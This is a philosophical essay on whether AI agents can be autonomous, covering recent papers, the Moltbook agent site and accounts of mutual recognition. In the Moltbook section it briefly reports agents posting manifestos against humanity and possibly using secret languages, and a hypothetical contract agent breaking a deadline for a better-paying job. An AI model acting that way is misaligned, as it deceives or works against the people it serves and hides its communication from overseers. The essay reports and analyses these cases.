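*Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency* (Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore, 2025) places autonomy on a spectrum. The spectrum runs from the basic machine autonomy of a self-driving car, which a remote-controlled car lacks because somebody has to steer it, to the full autonomy of some mature human beings. The paper places current AI systems near the lower end because they pursue objectives that people programmed into them, cannot authentically shape their engagement with the world, and cannot reflect critically on their own values.

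The argument about objectives is that a bacterium constantly adjusts to its surroundings to survive, while a machine-learning system optimises an outcome that somebody specified in advance. Formosa and colleagues add that language models such as ChatGPT respond mechanically to prompts, do not learn from experience as it happens, and do not adapt to new contexts.

Part of this argument is out of date. Nobody programmed the invoice fault into the coding agent. It received its objective in ordinary English that evening and had to work in code its makers had never seen. If it has long-term memory, the notes it saved that evening can change what it does a week later. *Agency in Humans and AI*, a working paper by Chai and Railton (2025, updated July 2026), also describes "test-time training", which lets an agent adapt its reasoning during a task.

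People still supply the agent's objective, but the bacterium didn't choose survival as its goal either, so having a goal fixed beforehand can't be the only difference between them. Formosa and colleagues need to show that survival is the bacterium's own goal in a way that repairing invoices is not the agent's. They appeal to the enactivist view of living things, so their argument depends on that view being correct.

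Formosa and colleagues base their objection about authenticity on two requirements. First, an autonomous agent must choose from an adequate range of worthwhile options. The man in the philosopher Joseph Raz's example lacks this range because he is stuck in a pit and can only decide whether to drink a drop of water now or later. Second, the agent's values must be its own. Formosa and colleagues compare current AI systems to people who grew up under severe oppression, because training imposes values that the systems cannot revise.

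A coding agent with a command line and an internet connection has far more options than the man in the pit. It is harder to say whether any of them is worthwhile to the agent, as opposed to useful for the developer's task. Developers now also impose values on models deliberately. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) describes Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers in light of principles that people wrote, and then trains on the rewritten answers.

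The comparison with oppression is not quite right. An oppressive upbringing is bad for a child partly because it overrides interests she already has, but an untrained model has no values to override. The model is more like Dennett's android, whose makers gave it a past it never lived, than Mele's Beth, whose dean had her values replaced. People who think installed values can never be an agent's own will still accept Formosa and colleagues' conclusion, but others will want to know whether the agent can now revise those values.

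Whether today's AI agents meet the conditions depends on critical reflection, where Formosa and colleagues make their best argument. They require an agent to be aware of itself as an agent that can examine and change the standards it uses to make choices, and to have attitudes such as self-respect and self-trust. They point out that a language model can produce the sentence "I respect myself" without having any self-respect.

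Today's agents reflect on their work in a limited way. Barandiaran and Almendros report that asking a model to review and correct its previous output can greatly improve its performance. The coding agent does something similar when it abandons its first repair. This is reflection about means, and nothing in the night's work required the agent to consider whether correct invoice dates were worth caring about. It could no doubt write a thoughtful paragraph on that question if the developer asked, but better evidence would be an agent that argued itself out of one of its standards and then acted differently on later tasks, without anyone asking it to change. Formosa and colleagues assert, but do not show, that current systems lack this capacity, and they may be right.

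### The bacterium again

Barandiaran and Almendros make the comparison with living things more carefully. They start from something that many definitions of agency have in common, which is that an agent does something by itself according to some goal or norm. From this they take three conditions:

- **Individuality:** the system produces, or at least sustains, itself as a distinct unit.
- **Normativity:** its norms come from what it needs in order to keep going.
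- **Interactional asymmetry:** it is the source of its dealings with its surroundings.

A bacterium swimming toward sugar meets all three conditions. The last condition is needed because a living being can benefit without doing anything. For example, a hospital patient benefits from a nurse's care, but the nurse is the one acting.

A bare language model falls well short of interactional asymmetry, because it runs only when prompted and keeps no trace of the exchange afterwards. Barandiaran and Almendros compare it to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes and photographs. They accept that similar aids, such as stored memory, partly free a model from merely reacting, because it can now rewrite the text it will respond to next. For example, the notes the coding agent writes at midnight affect the edit it makes at two in the morning.

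One piece of evidence in their case on normativity is dated. They say that a model can find its errors when asked but never "realizes" them otherwise. The coding agent finds its errors through failed tests while the developer is asleep. Still, the developer chose the standard that the tests enforce, and failing them does not harm the agent, whose own software would stay intact even if every test failed all night.

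On individuality, they ask whether the system is the input text, the fixed operations that transform it, or the underlying hardware. The same question arises for agents. The developer could replace the model with a rival company's overnight, keep the harness and the record, and still find the repair finished in the morning. A bacterium also replaces its parts, but it does so itself, whereas here the developer makes the change.

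Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that a language model is an automaton, which can operate without human help but cannot define its own identity or norms. This may not hold for every agent built on one. Suppose a developer gave an agent a bank account and let it run only while its earnings covered the rent on its server. The agent would have something like a need, which it could fail to meet. Barandiaran and Almendros could reply that the agent still doesn't make its own parts. But they accept that in animals and people a self-sustaining network of habits, and not only a metabolism, can be a basis for agency, so they would have to explain why a network of paid jobs could not.

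### Free will seen from outside

Frank Martela, a philosopher at Aalto University in Finland, reached a nearly opposite verdict in *Artificial intelligence and free will* (2025). In the abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Does AI Have Free Will?*, he says that an entity has free will if it has intentional agency, has genuine alternatives and can control its actions. He tests for these conditions by asking whether we need to assume them to understand and predict what the entity does. If we do, he considers the entity to have "functional free will", which he distinguishes from consciousness and from "physical free will", in which intentions would alter chains of physical causes.

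Martela applies the test to two systems, Voyager and a fictional assassin drone called Spitenik. *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning* describes how Voyager, an agent that uses a language model to play the video game Minecraft, builds a library of skills through experiments it selects for itself. Martela argues that the only viable way to explain either system is to say that it has goals, faces alternatives and acts on its intentions. Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will* reports his view that the two cases apply broadly to current agents built on language models. Only the Voyager case is evidence about a real agent.

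The three conditions come from the philosopher Christian List. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025) applies them to AI but does not set out to show that any current system meets them. The most exact part of his account is the definition of control, by which a mental state controls an action if the person would not have acted without that state, and would still have acted with it in similar circumstances. For example, a committee member's intention to vote yes controls the raising of her arm, but the exact state of her neurons does not, because she would have raised her arm even if a few of them had fired differently.

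A developer could run this test on the coding agent by restarting it twice. First, she could ask it to fix customers' names and see whether it left the dates alone. Then she could give it the original request in a slightly different copy of the code and see whether it still worked on the dates. The agent would very probably pass. A computer's circuits may allow only one next step, but List argues that it can still meet the condition of alternative possibilities if several courses of action are open when we describe it in terms of its goals and beliefs.

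This could attribute free will to too many systems. A chess computer also considers moves and selects the one it rates best. List denies that it has free will because we can describe it equally well as a rule that takes each board position to the next, without mentioning choice. He would attribute free will only where treating a system as a chooser explains its behaviour clearly better than the alternatives. The coding agent is a more plausible candidate, because "It tried a different file because the first repair broke four tests" is much more informative to the developer than a list of the model's calculations would be.

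List also disagrees with Dennett about what such an explanation establishes. In some of his writings, Dennett holds that what makes something an agent is that we can usefully predict it by treating it as one. List thinks this is only evidence of agency, just as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive but doesn't give her the ability. On List's view, an agent could have free will before anyone had tried to explain its behaviour, and a tempting explanation could be wrong.

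Martela contradicts Formosa and colleagues about goals. Both use the intentional stance, but Formosa and colleagues call the goal-directedness it reveals in AI "more apparent than real", while Martela thinks that needing the stance is enough for an AI to count as having goals. They conflict less about self-governance than their conclusions suggest. After the dean has her brainwashed, Beth still has goals, faces alternatives and acts on her intentions. She meets all three of Martela's conditions, but Mele would still deny that she is autonomous, because the conditions do not cover how she came by her values or whether she can reconsider them.

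Martela's practical conclusions are also modest. In an interview for ZME Science's *Does AI have free will?*, he compares an AI agent to a dog that attacks a child. People blame the dog and try to train it, but its owner is still responsible. He likewise holds a drone's developer mainly responsible for what the drone does. List thinks that great apes plausibly have free will in his sense, though animals largely lack the capacity for moral thought. An agent could therefore have this kind of free will and still be far from giving itself a moral law, as Kant required.

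### Agency by degrees

Chai and Railton split agency into seven capacities, each a matter of degree, rather than giving a single verdict. One of the seven, which they call autonomy, is exercising the others more or less without outside control. The other six are representing one's surroundings, having goals, assigning expected values to possible actions, selecting among those actions, planning and monitoring progress, and learning when results differ from expectations.

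A sponge larva has a low profile on these dimensions because it can swim toward light and find a place to settle but cannot plan. A robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room and turns itself on when the floor is dusty also has a low profile. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that either is an agent of a limited kind. An agent has a much higher profile if, when asked only to buy a cinema ticket, it checks the showings, reads reviews, considers what its user usually likes and buys the ticket without further prompting.

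According to *The Embodied Hijack*, which also distinguishes kinds of agency, conversational language models can make things happen and solve problems in pursuit of goals. They only simulate social participation, and they lack biological self-maintenance and the core of moral agency. Formosa and colleagues can deny that today's AI agents have agency only because they require more of an agent than the capacity to act in pursuit of goals.

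Chai and Railton's "autonomy" is close to operational independence, and a high score on it doesn't show that an agent governs itself. They say that, for now, operators mostly set AI agents' goals, leaving the agents free to form sub-goals and carry out plans. But the idea of agency doesn't require this limit. Animals and people also revise their final goals, which Chai and Railton think helps them adapt to changing circumstances. If they are right, developers who want more adaptable agents have a reason to relax the limit, so it may not last.

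### A proof and its problem

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematics problems. The company withdrew three of the manuscripts over a sign error, Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (October 2026). The model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with one prompt each, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026).

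After that prompt, the model chose its own route to a proof. It had to work out which intermediate results to prove, which known theorems to use and when to give up on an approach. Nobody had solved the problem before, so no programmer could have scripted the route in advance. But the problem and the aim of solving it came from outside the model, and OpenAI decided which manuscripts to publish and which to withdraw.

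An agent can be self-governing even when someone else assigns its problem, as an employee can. But a doctoral student can come to think that the problem her supervisor gave her is dull, or that a related one matters more, and change direction. We can't tell from the manuscripts whether the model could do the same, because each prompt contained one problem and a request for an answer.

A more informative experiment would give the model all 4,000 problems and enough computing time for fifty, with no instruction about which to attempt. Researchers could check whether it picked roughly the same fifty when they shuffled the list or reworded the request, and whether it dropped a problem on learning that the result would be of no use to anyone. If it did both, that would be some evidence that the model had its own standards for what is worth proving. On Hakli and Mäkelä's account, its autonomy would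 also depend on where those standards came from.

Checking that a proof is correct doesn't show whether its author is autonomous. The Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, reported in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026) that about 45% of the papers came with code that a computer can check. A proof checker can establish that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but it would give the same result whether the author was a self-governing mathematician or a program with no aims.

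Researchers can list, for any agent, which decisions they made and which they left to the agent. *LLM-driven design of physics-constrained constitutive models* does this for two agents, the Creator and the Inspector, that design neural networks to model how materials respond to force. The researchers fixed the order in which the agents take turns and wrote the Inspector's numerical tests. The Creator chooses the network's architecture and how to train it, and the Inspector's verdicts determine how many revisions follow. The researchers call the Creator "constrained but expressive". All of its choices serve a goal that the researchers set.

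In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, unaided, 46% of the research tasks handed to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The October rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

These figures measure only operational independence. The difference between 79% for watching a training run and 25% for writing code doesn't show that an agent governs itself more during the first task.

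### Who wrote the posts on Moltbook?

Moltbook opened in late January 2026 as a discussion site where only AI agents were supposed to post. Within days, agents seemed to have founded a religion called Crustafarianism, discussed their own consciousness and issued manifestos against humanity. *Agents in the Wild*, a study of 27,269 of these agents, describes governance, economies and organised religion as developing spontaneously. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) likewise assumes that no human users were in the loop.

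*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) gives several reasons to doubt that the agents on Moltbook acted autonomously. Researchers at the security company Wiz found that anyone could access Moltbook's database, which showed that about 17,000 human accounts operated the 1.5 million agents the site claimed to have. Journalists at 404 Media found that people could post directly as any agent.

Li tried to separate human prompting from the agents' scheduled activity by looking at the timing of posts. The heartbeat in OpenClaw, the software behind the agents, wakes each one every four hours or more, while a person can prompt an agent at any moment. For each agent, Li calculated the coefficient of variation (CoV) of the gaps between its posts:

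CoV = standard deviation of the gaps ÷ average gap

An agent with gaps between posts of 4.0, 4.2, 3.9 and 4.1 hours has a coefficient of variation (CoV) of about 0.03. One with gaps of 0.2, 0.3, 11 and 0.5 hours has a CoV above 1.5. Li counted agents with a CoV below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% counted as autonomous, 54.8% counted as human-influenced and 29.9% fell in between.

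Li also traced six themes that had made headlines to the first agent that posted on each, and none of those agents clearly counted as autonomous by Li's method. The posts about consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency started with agents that posted at irregular intervals. The first anti-human post came from an agent in the middle group, but such posts became about seven times rarer after a shutdown that forced owners to reconnect their agents, which Li takes as a sign that people had been driving the posts. Talk of "my human" echoed suggestions in the site's instructions to agents. The evidence on secret languages was mixed.

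The percentages are less reliable than they look. Li had no posts of known origin to test the method on, and had to leave out the 82% of agents with fewer than five posts. More importantly, an agent can post irregularly without a person prompting it. An agent that wakes every four hours and posts on a random half of those occasions would have a CoV of about 0.71, so Li's method would put it in the middle group even if nobody ever prompted it. If it sometimes published several posts in one session and then nothing for a day, its CoV could easily exceed 1.0. The method rates agents that post at regular intervals as the most autonomous, but those agents may have the least choice about whether to post.

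Li tested the method mainly against the shutdown, which lasted about 44 hours. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours afterwards, 87.7% had irregular timing, and Li concludes that human-operated agents returned first. But Li also attributes a high share of agents with regular timing in the days after the restart to their resuming before the human operators did, which conflicts with that conclusion. If every agent needed its owner to restore its access, as Li also says, the order of return may mostly reflect when the owners noticed.

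Another study that used timing came to a different conclusion. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) argues that posting on Moltbook was predominantly automated. It flags an agent as possibly human-controlled if it meets at least three of four criteria:

- It makes under 10% of its posts between midnight and 8 a.m. US Eastern Time.
- It goes silent for more than 12 hours at a stretch.
- Its hourly activity is more uneven than that of 90% of the agents in the sample.
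- It makes over 90% of its posts at weekends.

This test can also misclassify a person as a machine. A woman in Shanghai who typed every post herself during office hours would be active in the middle of the American night. She would fail the first criterion and probably the last.

Other researchers have been more cautious. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026) accepts Li's figure of 54.8% but says that the origin of individual agents' posts is still unknown. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) argues that public traces alone cannot show how much of the activity is due to human prompting and how much to agent autonomy. The sites' operators and the agents' owners have better evidence, since session logs would show whether a person had sent a prompt just before a post.

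Such a log would show who or what produced the post. If a person typed the founding announcement of Crustafarianism, then readers who credited it to an agent were wrong, and the post is not evidence that agents invent religions. But that would not show that the agent lacked self-governance, just as a ghostwritten speech doesn't show that the senator who delivers it can't think for herself. Nor would it show whether other agents took up the religion without prompting. In an intermediate case, an owner might tell her agent to start a religion but let the model decide all of its doctrines.

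A log showing no human prompt would also not settle whether an agent governs itself. For *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), researchers ran their own agents on Moltbook. A timer woke each agent every 20 minutes, and it followed seven steps from an instruction file in order, including replying to any comments on its posts. No person asked for any particular reply, but the researchers had decided that the agents would reply and when. Four other accounts produced about a third of all the comments in Li's data. When several of them commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart, which suggests a script. Nobody typed those comments individually either, and few people would attribute them to self-governing agents. To find out whether an unprompted post came from a self-governing agent, an investigator would have to learn how the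 agent acquired the aim behind the post and whether any reason could have led it not to post.

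## Can recognition by a community make an agent autonomous?

Some philosophers think that whether an agent governs itself depends partly on its relations with others. On their view, an agent governs itself only if it can commit itself to things, and a commitment requires somebody else who can hold the agent to it.

### Three claims about recognition

In these debates, to recognise someone is to treat her as having a certain standing, such as the authority to bind herself and to answer for what she does. A philosopher who says that autonomy depends on recognition may be making any of three claims:

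1. Recognition helps autonomy develop.
2. Recognition is necessary for autonomy, so an agent without it is not autonomous.
3. Recognition is sufficient for autonomy, so an agent that has it needs nothing else.

The first claim does not imply that autonomy consists in anything other people do. A girl may need a patient teacher to learn to swim, but her staying afloat afterwards does not consist in the teacher's patience. By contrast, the treasurer of a chess club is treasurer only while the club treats her as treasurer, however good she is with money. Under the second and third claims, an autonomous agent is more like the treasurer than the swimmer.

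Much of the evidence about recognition supports only the first claim. In *The Social Dimension of Autonomy*, the philosopher Antti Kauppinen reviews several versions of that claim. One is that children learn to question their aims in a language that other people teach them. The philosopher Axel Honneth adds that people need self-trust, self-respect and self-esteem to use this ability, and that these come from being loved, respected and valued by others.

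Kauppinen accepts that this is usually how people develop, but he thinks there could surely be slaves who respected themselves even though nobody else ever had. He also sees "a danger of false advertising" when Honneth calls autonomy profoundly intersubjective. Someone who thinks autonomy lies wholly within the individual can accept everything Honneth says about its causes. Similarly, a language model learns much of what it can do from text that people wrote, but that would not make any autonomy it had depend on what people think of it now.

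### Authority and responsibility

In *Recollection and Recognition*, the American philosopher Robert Brandom (2019) attributes a stronger claim to Hegel. Suppose Nadia promises her neighbour Tom that she will feed his cat while he is away. Brandom would distinguish the normative statuses in this arrangement from people's attitudes toward them.

He works with two basic statuses, authority and responsibility. Nadia has a responsibility to feed the cat, and Tom has the authority to complain if she forgets or to excuse her. He also works with two basic attitudes, attributing and acknowledging. Tom attributes the responsibility to Nadia when he leaves without asking anyone else to feed the cat. Nadia acknowledges it when she sets an alarm for the cat's dinner.

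People can have these attitudes even when no matching status exists. If Tom misheard and Nadia promised nothing, he attributes a responsibility that she doesn't have. Brandom calls a status "virtual" when it exists only as the object of somebody's attitude. The models in the table differ on what turns a virtual status into an actual one.

| Model | What makes Nadia responsible for the cat | The other person's part |
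|---|---|---|
| Obedience | A superior, such as her employer, assigns her the job | Creates the responsibility alone |
| Autonomy (Kant) | She takes the job on herself | Ought to respect her authority to do so |
| Mutual recognition (Hegel) | She takes it on, and someone whom she accepts as entitled to hold her to it does so | Creates the responsibility together with her |

Brandom mentions the obedience model only in passing, as a traditional way of thinking about norms. He does allow a sense of "responsible" in which other people's attitudes are enough to make someone responsible, and he names it after the Queen's shilling, the coin British recruiting officers gave new soldiers. A man who took the coin had enlisted, even if he didn't know what taking it meant. Brandom thinks this sense is important but not yet full-blooded, because it leaves out whether the man has acknowledged anything.

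On Brandom's reading of Kant, people can make themselves responsible just by taking themselves to be responsible, and autonomy is the authority to do this. Other people have a duty to respect that authority, but a rational being has it whether or not they do. If all the neighbours ignored Nadia, they would be treating her badly, but she could still make herself responsible.

Brandom's Hegel agrees that people are responsible only for what they acknowledge. He denies that anyone has the authority to bind herself independently of what others do. For Nadia's promise to bind her, several attitudes must be in place:

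- Nadia and Tom each treat the other as someone who can take on commitments and hold others to theirs. Brandom calls this general recognition.
- Nadia acknowledges the particular responsibility for the cat.
- Tom attributes that responsibility to her and holds her to it.

Brandom takes these attitudes to be individually necessary and jointly sufficient, so he defends both the second and the third claim, but he holds that recognition is sufficient only when it is mutual. A family might treat a teddy bear as a promise-maker and scold it for breaking its word, but this would not give the bear any authority to bind itself, because the bear doesn't acknowledge the promise or recognise the family.

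### Why a private commitment might not bind

Kant's model is simpler, so Hegel's needs an argument. Suppose Nadia commits herself to feeding a stray cat and tells nobody. One day she runs out of cat food and puts down cornflakes instead. If she alone decides whether this counts as feeding the cat, she cannot fail to keep her commitment, and a commitment she cannot fail to keep doesn't require anything of her. Brandom quotes Wittgenstein's remark that if whatever seems right to me is right, then "here we can't talk about 'right'".

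When Nadia makes the promise to Tom, she gives him the authority to hold her to it, and she can't then change what "feed" means to suit herself. In Brandom's own example, someone who claims that a coin is copper commits herself to everything that follows from that, whether or not she knows about it. Copper conducts electricity, so a listener can hold her to the consequence that the coin does too.

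Hegel imagined a Master who claims authority without any responsibility to others. On Brandom's reading, the Master cannot commit himself to anything, since that would mean letting his success depend on something besides his own attitude. Hegel regards Kant's autonomous individual as the most enlightened version of the same mistake.

A private commitment may also be too easy to cancel. Someone who receives a promise can release the person who made it, so if Nadia makes a promise to herself, she can release herself as soon as it becomes a nuisance. Jack Samuel (2022), in *Toward a Post-Kantian Constructivism*, compares this to a president who uses his own authority to appoint an official to oversee him. The president can only appear to obey, because he can withdraw the official's authority whenever he dislikes an order.

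These arguments make the recognition account of self-governance attractive. Nadia's standard is her own because she took it on, and it is more than a passing wish because somebody can hold her to it.

A Kantian could answer that reason itself supplies a moral law that nobody can release herself from. Samuel reports that many people doubt any substantive morality follows from such a thin conception of rational agency. But even if they are right, it follows only that reason leaves a good deal open, and something other than recognition might settle the rest.

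The argument about content also seems to establish less than Brandom needs. A sailor alone on an island can resolve to keep an accurate calendar and then miscount the days. He is wrong even if he never finds out, because he learned what "day" means before the shipwreck, and the sun rises whether he counts or not. He needs a standard that doesn't change with his opinion, and he probably got it from other people, but it's not clear that anyone has to hold him to it now, as Brandom's model requires. Two people could also agree to call cornflakes cat food, so Brandom still has to say whether a whole community can be wrong.

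Another puzzle is how recognition could begin. J. G. Fichte, a German philosopher who influenced Hegel, argued in 1796 that people become aware of their own freedom only when another free being calls on them to act. Somebody must therefore have called on the first human beings, and Fichte concluded that it was a rational being who was not human. Kauppinen remarks that Fichte had turned a problem for his theory into a proof of the existence of God. Brandom's model avoids the problem because neither party has to recognize the other first. Their attitudes take effect together, much as a handshake happens only when both people take part.

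### Slavery and the exercise of autonomy

Kauppinen also defends a version of the second claim. He describes Jim, a slave who grew up free, weighs reasons as well as anybody, respects himself and has a plan for his life. Jim's master can impose other plans on him at any time. A free man could have exactly the same psychology, but Kauppinen holds that Jim is not autonomous, because he cannot direct his life by his own judgement. Kauppinen says much the same of Spartacus, who led a slave revolt against Rome. Spartacus may have rebelled autonomously, but he was not an autonomous person, since his circumstances never let him direct the course of his life.

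Jim's master dominates him, but Kauppinen also describes people whom society deprives of autonomy in other ways. One is a woman attracted to women in a state that leaves no room for such relationships. Another is a policeman who weighs 145 kilograms and wants only to settle down with somebody. A third scrubs floors for the minimum wage and can barely pay for her trailer.

For Kauppinen, autonomy requires more than recognition. An autonomous agent must also respond to reasons, trust her own judgement, and have enough money to compete for the opportunities open to her. The rules of the practices she lives by must reflect her reasons, and she must accept that they do and have a chance to ensure it.

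One could object that Jim's master has taken away his freedom but not his self-governance. Jim still decides what to think, what to hope for, and what to do in the few matters left to him. Kauppinen answers that people value exercising autonomy, not just being capable of it, and that Jim has only the capacity. The disagreement is partly about which of Feinberg's senses of "autonomy" matters, the capacity to govern oneself or actually doing so. Kauppinen's answer is persuasive for Jim but less so for the lonely policeman, who seems to govern himself and to be unhappy.

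Jim would be just as badly off if his master privately thought of him as an equal but kept the power to overrule him. Objective recognition, as Kauppinen calls it, consists largely of rules and powers, so people can't provide it just by thinking or speaking well of somebody. By this standard, an AI agent with its own reasons and plans would not be autonomous if its operator could override them at will, even if everyone who dealt with it praised its independence.

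### Answering for oneself

*Recognition and social freedom* objects that Honneth treats recognition as a support that a person no longer needs once she has grown up. Its alternative, the "normative authorisation" account, makes recognition part of freedom itself. A person is free if others recognise her as a "discursive equal", meaning someone who can give reasons for what she does and assess the reasons others give. They must also be able to recognise her particular reasons as appropriate for her to act on, given her values and projects.

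An autonomous person doesn't have to justify herself constantly, but she must be able to do so with reasons of her own. The paper uses the philosopher Andrea Westlund's example of a wife who defers to her husband so completely that she reasons from his point of view. If someone asks her why the couple is moving to another city, she can give only his reasons. Her friends might be willing to hear her own, so her lack of autonomy need not come from a lack of recognition. The example therefore counts against the third claim, at least if recognition only means that others are ready to treat a person as their equal.

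The overnight coding agent might look like the deferential wife. If the developer asked why it had repaired the invoice dates, it could truthfully say that she had told it to. An employee might give the same answer, but if asked why she follows her employer's instructions, she could mention her salary, an interest in the work or a promise. An agent could also give such a reason, but the developer would want to know whether that reason had affected what it did.

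The account also has trouble with a woman who fights against a deeply patriarchal society in which almost nobody treats her as able to answer for herself, since it would be perverse to say that she has no autonomy. *Recognition and social freedom* replies that somebody will usually recognise her, that social freedom is only one dimension of autonomy, and that autonomy comes in degrees, so she has some and would have more if others listened. These replies are sensible, but they weaken the second claim, because they make recognition necessary for a fuller kind of freedom while allowing that someone can govern herself to some degree without it.

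The account is most useful for explaining why people whose reasons go unrecognized are less free as well as less happy. Doctors used to regard trans identities as a sign of failed development, and a patient who told such a doctor why she wanted to change sex could not get him to recognize her reasons as reasons. However, her reasons were presumably just as good before any doctor could appreciate them, which suggests that the doctor's recognition affected what she could do with them more than whether they were hers.

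### The corporate precedent

People already treat some things that aren't human beings as having rights and duties. A corporation can own property, sue and be sued. The legal scholar Migle Laukyte (2017), in *Artificial agents among us*, argues that if corporations and other group agents have rights because they meet certain conditions, artificial agents that meet the same conditions should have similar rights. She adapts four conditions from the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit:

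- **Rationality:** the agent represents its surroundings, has goals, and acts in ways that make sense as an attempt to reach them.
- **Interaction:** it deals with other agents.
- **Responsibility:** it faces choices that matter morally, can judge them, and controls which one it makes.
- **Personhood:** it can take part in a system of mutual obligations and knows what others expect of it.

Laukyte illustrates the third condition with a military robot that comes upon a child soldier about to shoot at civilians. The robot faces a choice that matters morally whether or not it considers the morality. Judging that choice is harder, and Laukyte admits that artificial agents have the most difficulty here. A corporation can rely on its members to judge, since a board of directors can see that a plan is unfair, but an artificial agent has no members. Language models can now competently describe whom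 each option would harm, so the gap is smaller than it was in 2017, but Laukyte's condition also requires the agent to use such judgements when it acts.

The analogy may well be good enough to support some legal rights, but it doesn't show that recognition makes an agent autonomous. Laukyte argues that people should recognise the agent because it already has the required capacities, much as Socrates thought the gods loved pious acts because they were pious. The rights then enable the agent to use those capacities. Laukyte's notion of autonomy for artificial agents is also fairly modest, roughly that they learn from experience and act over long periods without direct control. Designers confer this autonomy on an agent, and it grows as the agent learns.

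The word "recognise" has two meanings that can be confused. It can mean reporting a fact, as when a court recognises a signature as genuine, or giving a status, as when a court recognises a company as a legal person. Laukyte's agents need the first kind of recognition before they have a claim to the second.

### Robots that depend on people

Roboticists usually measure a robot's autonomy by how little it needs people. Pianca and Santucci (2022), in *Interdependence as the key for an ethical artificial autonomy*, think a robot that works among people must depend on them before it can become autonomous. It has to learn from others how to behave, because programmers cannot write down in advance every rule that applies in a home or a hospital. In their view, a long enough list of rules would also make the robot so predictable that it would be automatic rather than autonomous.

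A hospital robot that delivers medicines might learn from the nurses' reactions not to enter a room while a doctor is giving a family bad news. As it gets better at such judgements, the staff might let it work on more wards with less supervision. On Pianca and Santucci's account, the robot's autonomy is something people grant by degrees rather than an intrinsic property, so the same robot may have more of it on one ward than on another.

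The robot in this example depends on the nurses to learn how to behave, which illustrates the first claim about recognition. It also depends on the staff for permission to work alone, but this concerns only its operational independence. Neither kind of dependence gives the robot the authority to bind itself.

Pianca and Santucci say that robots are far from governing themselves, since they can't decide their own ends. They also describe the mutual dependence between robots and people as instrumental, because the robot needs people for its moral learning and people need an adaptable robot to do useful work. This dependence falls well short of Hegel's mutual recognition, in which each party has the authority to hold the other responsible.

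### Agency as a licence

A more radical view comes from sociology and anthropology. In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle argue that agency is something people attribute to one another in particular situations, not something an individual person or machine has. These attributions vary with the observer and the setting. Timaite and Castelle therefore consider it nonsense to say that AI models have "increasing agency", and recommend asking when people start to treat a system as an agent that can answer for what it does. They call such treatment social licensing, a term they take from the sociologist Fabian Anicker and his colleagues.

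Some of their evidence comes from grammar. In some languages, including Samoan, speakers can mark "the boy" differently in "the boy threw the rock", where he acts on something, than in "the boy fell". Anthropologists can use these markings as clues to who or what speakers regard as an agent. In a more recent study that Timaite and Castelle cite, some people who talked to a chatbot found it agent-like and others did not.

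This shows that attributions of agency vary, but not that being an agent consists in being regarded as one. Beliefs about which mushrooms are poisonous have also varied with local custom, but those beliefs don't determine whether a mushroom is poisonous. Timaite and Castelle would need a further argument that agency is different. The case is stronger for accountability than for agency in general, because a community partly decides whom to hold to account for a loss and on what terms.

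Timaite and Castelle warn that companies have something to gain from this decision, because a company may be able to shift blame onto its model if the public accepts the model as an agent. But if agency were nothing more than a licence, a company that persuaded everyone its model was an agent would not have deceived them about that, because the model would by then be one. Timaite and Castelle could still say that the public should have refused the licence. The best reasons for refusing would probably include facts about the model, for example that it can't compensate anyone or change its conduct when people blame it.

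### An agent that signs contracts

Laukyte notes that a right to make contracts brings a duty to perform them. Suppose a country allows AI agents to register, hold money and sign contracts in their own names. One agent agrees to translate a furniture maker's assembly manual by Friday for €400. It delivers on Monday, and a court takes €100 from its account.

On the obedience model, an agent is responsible if the law attributes a responsibility to it and enforces it. But the law could also require luggage lockers to pay for damaged suitcases out of their coin boxes, and nobody would conclude that the lockers had committed themselves to anything. If the agent has done no more than the lockers, it is responsible only in the same way as a man who took the Queen's shilling without knowing that doing so enlisted him in the army.

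The agent did send a message saying that it would deliver by Friday, but whether it thereby acknowledged a responsibility depends on what acknowledgement is. Samuel describes recognition as a practical attitude rather than a belief. Someone who recognises an object as holy handles it with care and feels uneasy when others mistreat it, and she might do so even if she denies that it is holy. On this account, how the agent acts on its promise is better evidence of whether it acknowledged a responsibility than the message it sent.

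Suppose another customer offers €2,000 on Wednesday for an urgent job that would make the manual late. An agent that compares €2,000 with a €100 penalty and takes the job is treating the penalty as a price. Another agent might ask the furniture maker to release it from the deadline, and meet the deadline if he refuses. That would look more like acknowledging a promise. Its developers may have trained it to behave this way, and Gransche would say it was only adjusting its processing to a rule. But parents also train children to keep promises. A better test would be how the agent weighs the promise against other considerations in situations its developers did not foresee, such as learning on Thursday that the assembly instructions are dangerous.

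Then the furniture maker complains that the captions on the diagrams are still in German. The agent had taken "the manual" to mean the main text. On Brandom's model, the agent's own reading does not settle what it promised, and it has to treat the complaint as a challenge that might be correct. It may concede the point or show him that his order excluded the diagrams. An agent that apologised and did whatever any customer demanded would be closer to the deferential wife. It would not be recognising anyone's authority to hold it to its word, because it would treat a bluff and a fair complaint the same way.

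Mutual recognition also requires the agent to attribute responsibilities to the furniture maker, who owes it €400. Sending him reminders is not enough, since billing software does that. It would be stronger evidence if the agent could excuse a late payment, for example by giving him another month because a flood had damaged his workshop, and everyone then treated the matter as settled. If he had to confirm the decision with the company that runs the agent, and the company could reverse it, the authority to excuse him would belong to the company.

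The furniture maker might accept all this and still regard the agent as a convenient way to buy translations. He would be following the rules for contracts without giving the agent the general recognition that Brandom's model requires, which is to treat it as someone who can take on commitments and hold others to theirs. On that model, the agent's responsibility for the manual would remain incomplete even though the court enforces it. The country's contract law could not supply this recognition, which lies in how the furniture maker and the agent treat each other.

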